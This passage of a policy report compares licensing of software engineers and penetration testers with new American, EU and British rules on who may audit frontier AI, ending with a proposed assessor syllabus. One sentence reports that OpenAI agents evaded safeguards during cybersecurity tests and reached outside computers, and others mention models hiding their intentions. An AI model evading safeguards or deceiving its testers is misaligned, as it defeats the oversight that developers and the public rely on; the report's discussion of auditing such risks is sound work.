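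According to Tripwire, a security software company, the first version ran to more than 800 pages and launched publicly in January 2020. For version 1.1, Rashid (2024), in *Foundations and Resources for the Community*, counted more than 115 authors, reviewers and advisers and more than 1,600 comments from the wider community. *The Cyber Expertise Diversity Survey* gives the number of areas as 21.

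Like the software guide, CyBOK leaves out emerging topics, but its editors also publish shorter guides to less settled subjects. According to CyBOK's *New resources*, material in these guides can become a candidate for the main text, "with caveats". A guide's authors, the project team and members of the public can all propose changes to it, under CyBOK's *Review and update process of Knowledge Guides (KGs) and Topic Guides (TGs)*. Keeping less settled material in separate guides is sensible for a young field, because an examiner can tell which material is firm enough to test.

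The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, uses CyBOK to describe the content of the degrees it certifies and the commercial courses it approves. Its page *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)* gives summer 2026 as the completion date for CyBOK's move from a government-funded project to a community interest company, a British type of company set up for public benefit. *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (2024) sets out a way for employers to chart what a team knows against CyBOK, find the gaps and check whether an outside supplier could fill them. This would help employers follow HSE's advice to set requirements for whole teams, though it maps only what people know, not how well they do the work.

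### The argument over licensing software engineers

In the United States, individual states license engineers. A candidate for the Professional Engineer licence normally needs an accredited degree, a pass in a general engineering examination, four years' experience and a pass in a second examination on one branch of engineering. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). No software examination existed, but Texas let engineers in any branch apply without an examination if they had at least 12 years' experience and endorsements from more licensed engineers than usual. By May 2002, 44 software engineers held the licence.

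Supporters of licensing pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, aircraft and factories, where mistakes could kill people. They argued that customers could not tell a competent developer from an incompetent one, and that a licence would identify qualified developers and could be taken away from negligent ones. Some supporters in Texas also thought that if computing people stayed out, others would write the rules for them, because the state's licensing board had at first seemed to regard software as a branch of electrical engineering.

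The ACM took the opposite view. Its council called licensing "premature" in May 1999, and in June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too focused on licences. Notkin (2000), in *SIGSOFT Annual Report*, reported that both the leaders and the members of the ACM's software engineering group were divided over licensing.

The ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software, chaired by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Its members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software, a vice president of a company that made implantable medical devices, and a lawyer who was also a testing expert. They met licensing officials, regulators and supporters of licensing, and concluded unanimously that the Professional Engineer licence would be neither practical nor effective for work on safety-critical software. Knight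 and Leveson explained why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002).

Many of their reasons concerned the American licence in particular:

- The general examination covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few software engineers had studied.
- After legal challenges from candidates, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which Knight and Leveson thought could not test skill in safety-critical software.
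- Examiners typically took three years to update an examination, and most states granted licences for life.
- The licence usually said only "Professional Engineer", so holders had to judge for themselves which work they were competent to do.

The IRSE scheme shows that a licence need not have these faults, but other objections would apply more widely. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for a company or the federal government, which covered almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. The task force also asked who would need a licence on a project that involved requirements writers, designers, coders, testers and managers. It worried that licensing would expose engineers to malpractice suits, and that courts and insurers might then increasingly decide what counted as good practice.

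The most important objection for any new field was that no agreed, comprehensive body of knowledge existed for engineering safety-critical software. Few of the techniques had been scientifically evaluated, so agreement would be hard to reach. The IEEE Computer Society was preparing a guide, but it would not fill the gap because its editors had deliberately excluded the special techniques that safety-critical software needs. They included only what most projects use, which was reasonable for a general guide but left out the knowledge that mattered most to a licence meant to protect the public. None of the 18 areas in the guide's current edition is devoted to safety.

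Knight and Leveson suggested alternatives, including government regulation, better education, pressure from insurers and independent inspection of the software itself. They thought each industry would have to find its own mix.

### An examination with few candidates

Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. For the next seven years, candidates had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. The Texas board, NSPE and two IEEE bodies campaigned for a software examination, which was first held in 2013.

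NCEES, the national council that sets engineering examinations, reported that 81 people took the software engineering examination in its first five sittings and 19 registered for the sixth, in April 2018. NCEES rules require a review of any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates at two sittings in a row. In February 2018 its board accepted a committee's advice to end the software examination after the April 2019 sitting. According to NSPE, which compared examinations held once a year, software had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering, and 317 for chemical engineering.

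Tim Miller, who ran examination services at NCEES, told NSPE that if people with software degrees were not taking the general examination, they would probably not take the specialist one either. He added that it was "tough" to attract candidates when state boards were not regulating the profession. IEEE-USA InSight also blamed the general examination, and recommended that software engineers who could pass it take the computer engineering examination, which covers some software topics. Knight and Leveson had foreseen both problems, and had said that most software engineers would not need a licence and would see little benefit in getting one voluntarily.

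### A buyer who requires the title

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) CHECK scheme approves companies to run these tests on government and critical national infrastructure systems. The scheme had always required testers to pass set examinations, but the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced that rule with a requirement for professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council.

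The UK Cyber Security Council is the cyber equivalent of the Engineering Council. It sets standards of competence and ethics, keeps a register and licenses other bodies to assess candidates. According to teiss' *The Associate Cyber Security Professional registration*, it originated in the government's 2016 cyber security strategy and received its Royal Charter in 2022. Its titles are Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. More than 100 people joined the register in the first cohort, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. In April, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the Associate title had opened to general applicants looking for their first job in the field.

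Unlike "Chartered Engineer", the three higher titles can be specific to a specialism. The Cyber Scheme is one of the licensed assessment bodies, and its *Professional Registration* page lists 15 specialisms, including incident response and security testing. Some are still in development, so people who work in them cannot yet apply.

Security testing opened early, and CHECK now requires its testers to hold a professional title in it. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, team leaders needed at least a Principal title by 31 March 2025, and team members needed at least a Practitioner title by 31 March 2026. Both need security clearance. CREST, one of the bodies that set the technical examinations, says title holders must also keep a valid technical certificate. A CHECK tester therefore needs proof of skill at a particular task as well as registration with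 a professional body.

CHECK also covers the company, which addresses some of the problems with a client relying on one person's certificate. The company must name someone accountable for the technical quality of the service. Each test has a named leader who is responsible for the team's conduct and signs the report. Companies must send the NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and the NCSC samples their work at random throughout the year, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024).

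The IRSE, by contrast, relies mainly on complaints to catch careless work between assessments. Sampling reports is better at this, but a report lists only what the testers found, so a reviewer would often have to repeat part of the test to discover what they missed. The NCSC also shares its sampling results only with the company concerned, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new titles have improved the tests.

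### What differed between the two fields

Four conditions help to explain why one title is now compulsory for a kind of work while the other attracted so few people.

| Condition | Software engineers in the United States | Penetration testers in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed core of knowledge | A general guide from 2004, without specialised safety techniques | CyBOK from 2019, and a separate framework for security testing |
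| A buyer who demands the title | Hardly any, because most employees were exempt | The government, for everyone on a CHECK team |
| Tasks an examiner can set | Multiple-choice questions on a very broad discipline | A test of a defined system, which an examiner can prepare |
| A body that can withdraw approval | State boards, which could fine engineers or remove their licences | The NCSC, which approves team members and can exclude companies |

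Demand from buyers probably mattered most. Two cases from different countries and decades cannot prove this, but the American licence offers a better comparison because engineers in every field dealt with the same kind of state boards and took examinations from the same council. In 2001, Knight and Leveson reported, about 40% of civil engineers held the licence, against 10% of electrical engineers. They attributed the generally low numbers to how few engineers serve the public directly or sign documents that a state requires. Civil engineers often do both, so the licence was much more useful to them.

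Withdrawing a licence also has little effect when buyers do not demand it. A software engineer whose employer does not require the licence can lose it and keep doing the same work. A penetration tester who loses NCSC approval cannot stay on a CHECK team, but might still find clients outside government, where using CHECK is optional (Pen Test Partners, *A buyer’s guide to CHECK in 2025*).

Security testing is also easier to examine than software engineering. An examiner can build a small network, hide weaknesses in it and see how many a candidate finds. Good software engineering becomes apparent over years and through the work of many people, and multiple-choice questions test little of it.

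The agreed core seems to explain less of the difference than one might expect. A published body of knowledge existed when the American examination began, but it did not attract candidates. CHECK bases its requirements on the Council's framework for security testing, which covers a much smaller subject than CyBOK. If the government had needed agreement on all of cyber security before requiring penetration testers to hold a title, it might still have no such requirement, because the Council is still developing its list of specialisms.

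### Can a licence come too early?

The ACM's council worried that the public would take a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could produce reliable software. The council thought the state of knowledge was too immature to support that claim. Business groups in California have since made a similar argument against proposals for AI auditors.

The examination for a premature licence could also require methods that practitioners are about to abandon, or keep out good people who learned the subject by an unusual route. If the pass mark is set at minimal competence, the licence may do almost nothing to improve difficult work, as the task force warned, yet still give clients a reason to stop asking questions.

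The American examination closed for lack of candidates, which does not show that the ACM was right about this. Too few people took it to show whether licensed engineers wrote safer software than anyone else. The ACM's argument lacks a test for when a field is ready. Its council opposed licensing "at this time" in 1999, and an occupation could repeat that position indefinitely. Planning for a licence can also help produce the missing agreement, as it did when Bourque and colleagues used an imagined licensing examination to decide what belonged in their guide.

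Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, 15 years before the first examination in their subject. The NCSC instead required examinations in one kind of work from the beginning, and added professional titles once a chartered body existed to award them. This order kept the risk of a premature licence small, because the approval only ever certified the ability to do one fairly well-understood task. The NCSC reviews the CHECK standard every year, whereas American examiners typically took three years to update a paper.

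The NCSC tells buyers in its guide that it has not assessed any CHECK company's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as the computers that control industrial equipment. Some companies may have the right experience, but buyers have to verify their claims and consider getting help from the manufacturer.

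## What laws and codes now ask of people who assess AI

In 2026 Illinois made outside audits compulsory for the largest AI developers, and California passed two laws on who may audit AI, although nobody had yet agreed what an AI auditor must be able to do. American lawmakers did not start, as the NCSC did, from a test of ability in one kind of work. The European Union has put qualifications for evaluators into a voluntary code, and standards bodies and professional associations have issued rules and certificates. Most of these measures deal with firms, and few provide for testing individuals.

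### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the act's most significant departure from the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

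The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Levi and colleagues summarise the signed act more simply, as requiring technical expertise in frontier model safety.

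Read literally, the engrossed wording concerns a firm's hiring record. A large consultancy that once engaged two specialists could meet it without assigning them to the audit. Two researchers who had just left an AI company to start their own firm might know far more but have no record of employing anyone.

Nobody checks the auditor's competence beforehand. The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency registers or examines auditors, so no agency can revoke an auditor's registration. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general might argue that an audit by an incompetent firm does not count. In that case, a court would be the first body to test the auditor's competence, and only after the audit.

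The act does require the audit report to list the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest they have. The lead auditor must sign the report, as the leader of a CHECK test does. Developers must publish it but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but a developer may make them read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also make it hard for auditors to show later how they reached a judgement, and so to build the work record that Generowicz and HSE want as evidence of competence.

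The audit is also narrower than the work of an independent safety assessor, who must judge whether the requirements are adequate as well as whether they were met. Each developer writes its own framework, which sets out the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic and the precautions the developer will take. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act and assesses its internal controls. A developer with badly chosen thresholds could therefore follow them and get a clean report. Checking whether a company followed its own framework takes mainly auditing skill, which may be why the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and lists no technical subjects that an auditor must know.

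### Independent verification organisations in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the measurements and methods to use. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation to be an AI auditor, so in principle one individual could become an IVO.

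The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply and what criteria they must meet. Applicants will have to send in their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify suitable methods
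- employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise"
- manages conflicts of interest, and accepts no payment that depends on its findings
- is independent of the party under assessment, with no operational or management dependence on it

Only the second item is about people. The law leaves the agency to decide what counts as "sufficient". The agency could accept a list of CVs or require something much more demanding, such as supervised trial assessments. The law directs it to draw on existing standards and best practices, and to hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

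The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence.

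However, the law sets no expiry date for a designation. An earlier draft would have had the state approve private certifying bodies for renewable three-year periods, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's drafts. Without an expiry date, the agency needs a reason to act against an IVO whose knowledge is out of date, whereas a signalling technician's licence lapses unless an assessor confirms that the holder has kept up. The agency may still be able to add a renewal rule when it writes its requirements.

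The status also became less powerful. Under the early version, if a certified model injured someone, courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

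The second change narrowed the judgement that IVOs would make. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes an earlier version that would have considered whether an IVO could verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk for its purpose. That is close to what a safety assessor decides. The final criteria mention only assessing risks and identifying methods, and they refer to systems "in operation", although many of the most important claims about frontier models concern the period before release.

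The framework is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so no developer has to use an IVO. The history of the American software engineering examination suggests that few will seek IVO status unless buyers or other laws demand it. Research groups that test models could become IVOs, because the law does not require IVOs to carry out legal compliance audits.

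### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It is stronger in one respect, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system's compliance with state law.

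The definition of a covered audit decides which assessors of frontier AI the law affects. Since California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, an audit of whether a company follows its framework would probably be covered. An outside team that a developer invites to test whether a model can hide its intentions probably would not be conducting a covered audit, because it examines the model and not the company's legal compliance. A court or the agency may interpret the definition differently.

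To register, auditors pay an annual fee and submit their business details, the laws they audit under, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must cite the standards they use and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. That explanation could be valuable to a client, although auditors may redact trade secrets. The act does not require certification or instruct the agency to test applicants, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

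The act's rules of conduct require an audit firm to ensure that the individuals on a job "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities necessary" for it, including any specialised expertise. The firm itself judges whether its staff meet this requirement, as under the ISA Working Group's framework. But the act also requires auditors to follow any further professional standards on competence that the agency adopts, so the agency could introduce real competence criteria without new legislation.

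The independence rules apply to individuals as well as firms:

- An auditor may not audit a system or control that it materially designed or operated.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the 2025 version of the bill, which would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company they audited within 12 months of finishing the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can apply the day after signing the report. In a field with few experts and several rich employers, the prospect of a job could influence an auditor as much as a fee does.

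The audit report must describe the limits of the work, including any gaps in evidence or access and any matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess. On the Cambrian line, such a statement might have shown Network Rail's panel that nobody had critically examined the GEST requirements, though it would have had to cover more than the assessor's remit.

Licensed accountants are partly exempt. They must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on report contents, independence and team competence as long as they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants are easier to hold to account than a new firm of AI researchers because they have a long-established licence, a code of conduct and a disciplinary board. But those arrangements developed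 around financial reporting, and the licence gives clients no evidence that the holder understands AI models. The accountants' code does require professional competence, so a conscientious accountant would bring in AI specialists or decline the work.

The agency learns of poor work from outsiders, as the IRSE does between assessments. Anyone can report misconduct through its website, and audit firms are forbidden to punish employees who do. The agency may then investigate and refer violations to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the register, but must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Nobody samples the auditors' reports in the way the NCSC samples those of CHECK companies.

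### Virginia, Congress and the White House

Among other states, Virginia and Connecticut have created working groups and pilot programmes to evaluate auditing and independent verification, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The trade association TechNet, in its letter opposing SB 813, attributes the pilot to Connecticut, so Virginia's measure is presumably the working group. Neither measure, as described, sets qualifications for assessors. TechNet also mentions a proposal for verification organisations in Ohio.

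A federal draft came closer to creating a licence than anything the states have enacted. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft under which a federal centre would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspended or revoked their licences. Large developers would have had to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require third-party audits and override state laws that add new duties on the subject, but by September it had not advanced.

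On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory would not break the law by hiring an unqualified auditor.

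### Qualifications in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is more specific about assessors' backgrounds than the American laws are.

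The code gives three examples of suitable experience for a developer's own evaluation teams. The first is a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed research, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk being evaluated. The second is having designed a published or widely used evaluation for that risk. The third is three years of applied work in a relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience in a field whose knowledge transfers directly.

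These are records of achievement, which a developer can check quickly. The second is the most informative, because someone who has built a good evaluation for biological risk, for example, has had to think about how such a test can mislead. But designing an evaluation and reviewing someone else's are separate abilities, as Rae argued about safety techniques in general. A developer must also decide for itself whether knowledge from a neighbouring field transfers, and HSE's example of the engine programmer and the suspension system shows how easily it could get that wrong.

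Signatories must normally also use independent external evaluators, who need expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

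The drafters evidently expected a shortage of evaluators. The exception is realistic, but it lets the developer judge first which evaluators are qualified and whether it has looked hard enough for them. It also gives developers no particular reason to help train more evaluators.

The European Commission chooses the individual members of the EU's scientific panel on AI. Under the AI Act, they need up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission judges candidates on their records, without an examination. Its 2025 rules allow up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. Members advise the EU's AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks, but they do not audit developers.

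### Professional standards and private certificates

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government compared certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying assurance methods, and accrediting firms, and favoured the first. It thought the field too young for a certification scheme yet, so it planned to convene a consortium to develop what a scheme would need, including a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and guidance on the information assessors should be able to see. Of the instruments described here, this plan comes closest to the British engineering model, in which criteria are set before a register is opened. It covers AI assurance in general, from recruitment software to medical devices, so it would probably need a specialist section for frontier models.

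The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, also from 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation runs its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what they should contain. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what the certifying body's auditors and decision-makers must know, and accreditation bodies can check the certifying body against it. ISO/IEC 17024, by contrast, governs bodies that certify people. An auditor who is competent under ISO/IEC 42006 can tell whether a developer has a process for testing its models and follows it, but a management-system audit does not normally establish whether those tests would detect a dangerous ability.

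Private associations examine individuals directly. ISACA, an international association of information systems auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates had to already hold an established audit credential, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor, and pass an exam of 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers a certificate for people who manage AI governance, which also has a multiple-choice exam.

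A certificate of this kind can show that someone knows how companies manage AI and what an auditor should ask to see. It is useful evidence of competence for the sort of compliance audit that Illinois requires. But Knight and Leveson's objection to multiple-choice exams applies at least as strongly here, because a candidate can pass without ever having tested a model or decided whether a developer's evidence supports its claim.

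### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Demands on a person | Demands on an organisation | How it shows competence | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Lead auditor signs the report | Demonstrated competence; no financial ties | To the developer that hires it | No approval to withdraw |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 1 January 2028; voluntary) | Staff with "sufficient technical expertise" | Independence, sound methods, annual reports | Application to a state agency | Suspension or termination; no expiry date in the law |
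| California AB 1405 (registration compulsory from 2029) | No recent responsibility for the subject; no job talks during the audit | Registration; a team with the right skills between them | The firm's own judgement; accountants rely on their profession's rules | Removal after notice and a chance to respond |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No legal requirement | Signatories agree to an external auditor | No legal requirement | No legal force |
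| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Research, evaluation design or applied work relevant to the risk | External evaluators also need information security | Past work, which the developer checks | No approval to withdraw |
| EU scientific panel | Expertise in AI; independence from all providers | Does not apply | Selection by the Commission | Renewable two-year term |
| UK roadmap (planned) | A code of ethics and a skills framework | Guidance on access to information | Possibly certification or registration later | Not yet decided |
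| ISO/IEC 42006 | Knowledge needed to audit AI management systems | Procedures for competent, impartial audits | Accreditation of the certifying body | Loss of accreditation |
| ISACA certificate | An existing audit credential | Does not apply | Multiple-choice examination | Lapses if the holder does not maintain it |

Only the last two rows involve regular outside checks of what auditors know, and both concern auditing how an organisation manages AI.

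### Whether standards have to come first

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Californian bills in the legislature. In a joint letter against AB 1405, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the Chamber and three technology associations called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard audit procedures, rules of professional conduct for auditors, and enough resources for complex audits. According to the California Legislature's August 2025 analysis of the bill, the coalition also warned that premature audits could be costly and inconsistent, and could damage trust in auditing. The ACM had made a similar case against licensing software engineers.

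The coalition wanted auditors to be independent professionals with certified credentials, bound by clear standards and a duty of confidentiality, and to face legal consequences for misconduct. This is close to a licensed profession. AB 1405 finally required less, since auditors are asked to list their certifications in the register but can register without any.

As amended in June 2026, SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to set standards. The Chamber argued that no seven people could have enough expertise to oversee standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI. Lawmakers later dropped the commission, and the final law directs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups. This answers much of the Chamber's objection about expertise, but not the complaint that few suitable standards exist. After the signing, BSA, a software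 industry group, still called for California to build on national and international work instead of creating a separate regime.

Supporters agreed with much of the diagnosis but drew the opposite conclusion. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told the committee there were "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced AI, and that the two bills would start to supply them. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, argued that a new field needs structure to grow. Oakland Privacy expected new auditors to appear once there was a market, and thought a register would help businesses find them. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to independent oversight was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and to what standard.

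Both sides have interests in the outcome. The Chamber's members would pay for audits, and SB 813's sponsor had hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills, though OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would rather Congress set consistent standards for "assessor qualifications, security, and access". Anthropic has separately proposed that governments explore a licensing system for evaluators and arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

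The opponents were right that appropriate standards are lacking for now. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which is more or less an admission of this. But the opponents' alternative was weaker. In 2025 BSA suggested that lawmakers rely on companies' own impact assessments, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had evaded safeguards during its own cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computers. Waiting for standards also sets no deadline for writing them.

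The worst risk of acting early is that clients will take a state title as proof of ability. California's laws avoid this because registration involves no test, the state disclaims any endorsement, and the stricter status is optional. But clients will at first learn little about an assessor's competence from the register. Whether that changes depends mostly on how the agency defines "sufficient technical expertise", which it must do by 1 January 2028, the day the duty to commission audits begins in Illinois.

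## What an assessor of frontier AI safety claims would need to know

California's agency has to define "sufficient technical expertise" without an agreed account of what frontier AI assessors should know. Britain doesn't have one either. In June 2026, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a statement from the technology trade association techUK, said that people who check AI systems had no agreed competency framework, clear career paths or professional body. Much of the material for a syllabus already exists in safety engineering, guidance on testing models and reports on particular evaluations. But on some of the most important subjects, an examiner could write a good question today without being sure which answer was right.

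### The York body of knowledge

The closest thing to a syllabus is the *Body of Knowledge* from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which gives practical guidance on assuring and regulating robots and other autonomous systems. According to the university, it covers 67 topics in four areas: defining what the system must do, building it to do that, controlling departures from the required behaviour, and gaining approval to operate. Several topics would help an assessor of frontier AI, such as whether the training data were sufficient, how to verify a model after training, and how security affects safety.

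The list also reflects the kinds of machine it was written for. Some topics concern how a system senses and understands its surroundings, and much of the guidance comes from projects on cars, factories, healthcare and aviation. Engineers using the method start by defining the operating environment and the situations the system will meet. They can do this for a robot arm in a factory, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so this first step is the hardest to apply to frontier AI.

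In newer work, York researchers have tried to include such models. Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI. It combines a method for ethical arguments with two older York methods, AMLAS for machine-learning components and SACE for whole autonomous systems. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes SACE as guidance for assessors as well as developers and safety engineers. The University of York, which developed the combined approach, says it supports the safe deployment of frontier models, but even a well-structured argument cannot show an assessor whether a particular test would have caught a deceptive model.

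York also trains doctoral students in the safety assurance of autonomous systems that use AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* gives the project's dates as 2017 to 2028, so keeping the body of knowledge up to date with the technology after that will need new funding.

Another British document, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V3* from SCSC, a club for safety engineers, concentrates on what is special about autonomy and AI. It deliberately leaves staff competence to each organisation and does not address who should do the assessing.

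### Proposals for qualifying AI auditors

The most specific proposal for frontier AI comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to press for outside audits of the leading AI companies (Fortune, 2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they recommend a tiered accreditation programme.

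The lowest tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Above it, auditors could earn endorsements in particular specialties:

- capability evaluation
- alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended
- control, which is keeping a model from doing harm even if it does not
- information security
- cybersecurity
- biosecurity

Accredited staff would help an organisation gain accreditation, and people without credentials could still do defined technical tasks. Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in training academic researchers, because many already have the technical skills.

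This resembles British penetration testing, which combines individual titles with approval of firms. The recommendation names subjects but does not say what a candidate would have to do to earn an endorsement. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who carry out evaluations. They would presumably be among the first to apply, but they are also among the few people who know what the work requires.

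Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of listed companies. They suggest judging quality partly by whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would also be a good test of a syllabus, because if well-trained assessors kept disagreeing on a subject, it would suggest that the field had not yet settled what to teach.

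*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) defines a qualified auditor as an entity with expertise in the subject, independence from the developer and an established process for protecting sensitive information. Its candidates include METR and national AI safety institutes. Like most of the American laws, this definition describes organisations more than people.

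The British government has looked more closely at individual assessors, though across all of AI. For its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research centre, studied the skills of AI auditors. It found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, system testers need deeper technical knowledge, and both need to know the relevant risks, rules and sector. Firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The roadmap adds that no UKAS-accredited body issued any of the existing certificates.

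The consortium promised in the roadmap started work in June 2026 under BCS. It has a year to deliver the planned skills framework, code of ethics and guidance on access to information, and to design a registration process. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* reported that work on the three documents was under way. The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, but no organisation whose main business is testing frontier models. Observers and an industry group may supply knowledge of that testing. If they don't, the skills framework will probably contain little about frontier AI.

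These proposals and the British criteria for safety assessors together suggest a syllabus of nine parts: safety arguments, training and testing models, statistics, behaviour under test, evidence from a model's reasoning and internals, safeguards and security, the field in which harm could occur, the developer's organisation, and law and conduct.

### Challenging a safety argument

A developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen because the model scored poorly on a biology test. That conclusion follows only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, the questions covered the steps that novices find hard, and the model on sale is the one they tested. An assessor must be able to find such assumptions, even if the developer has not written them down, and decide what evidence would support each one, which nobody did for the signallers' screen on the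 Cambrian line.

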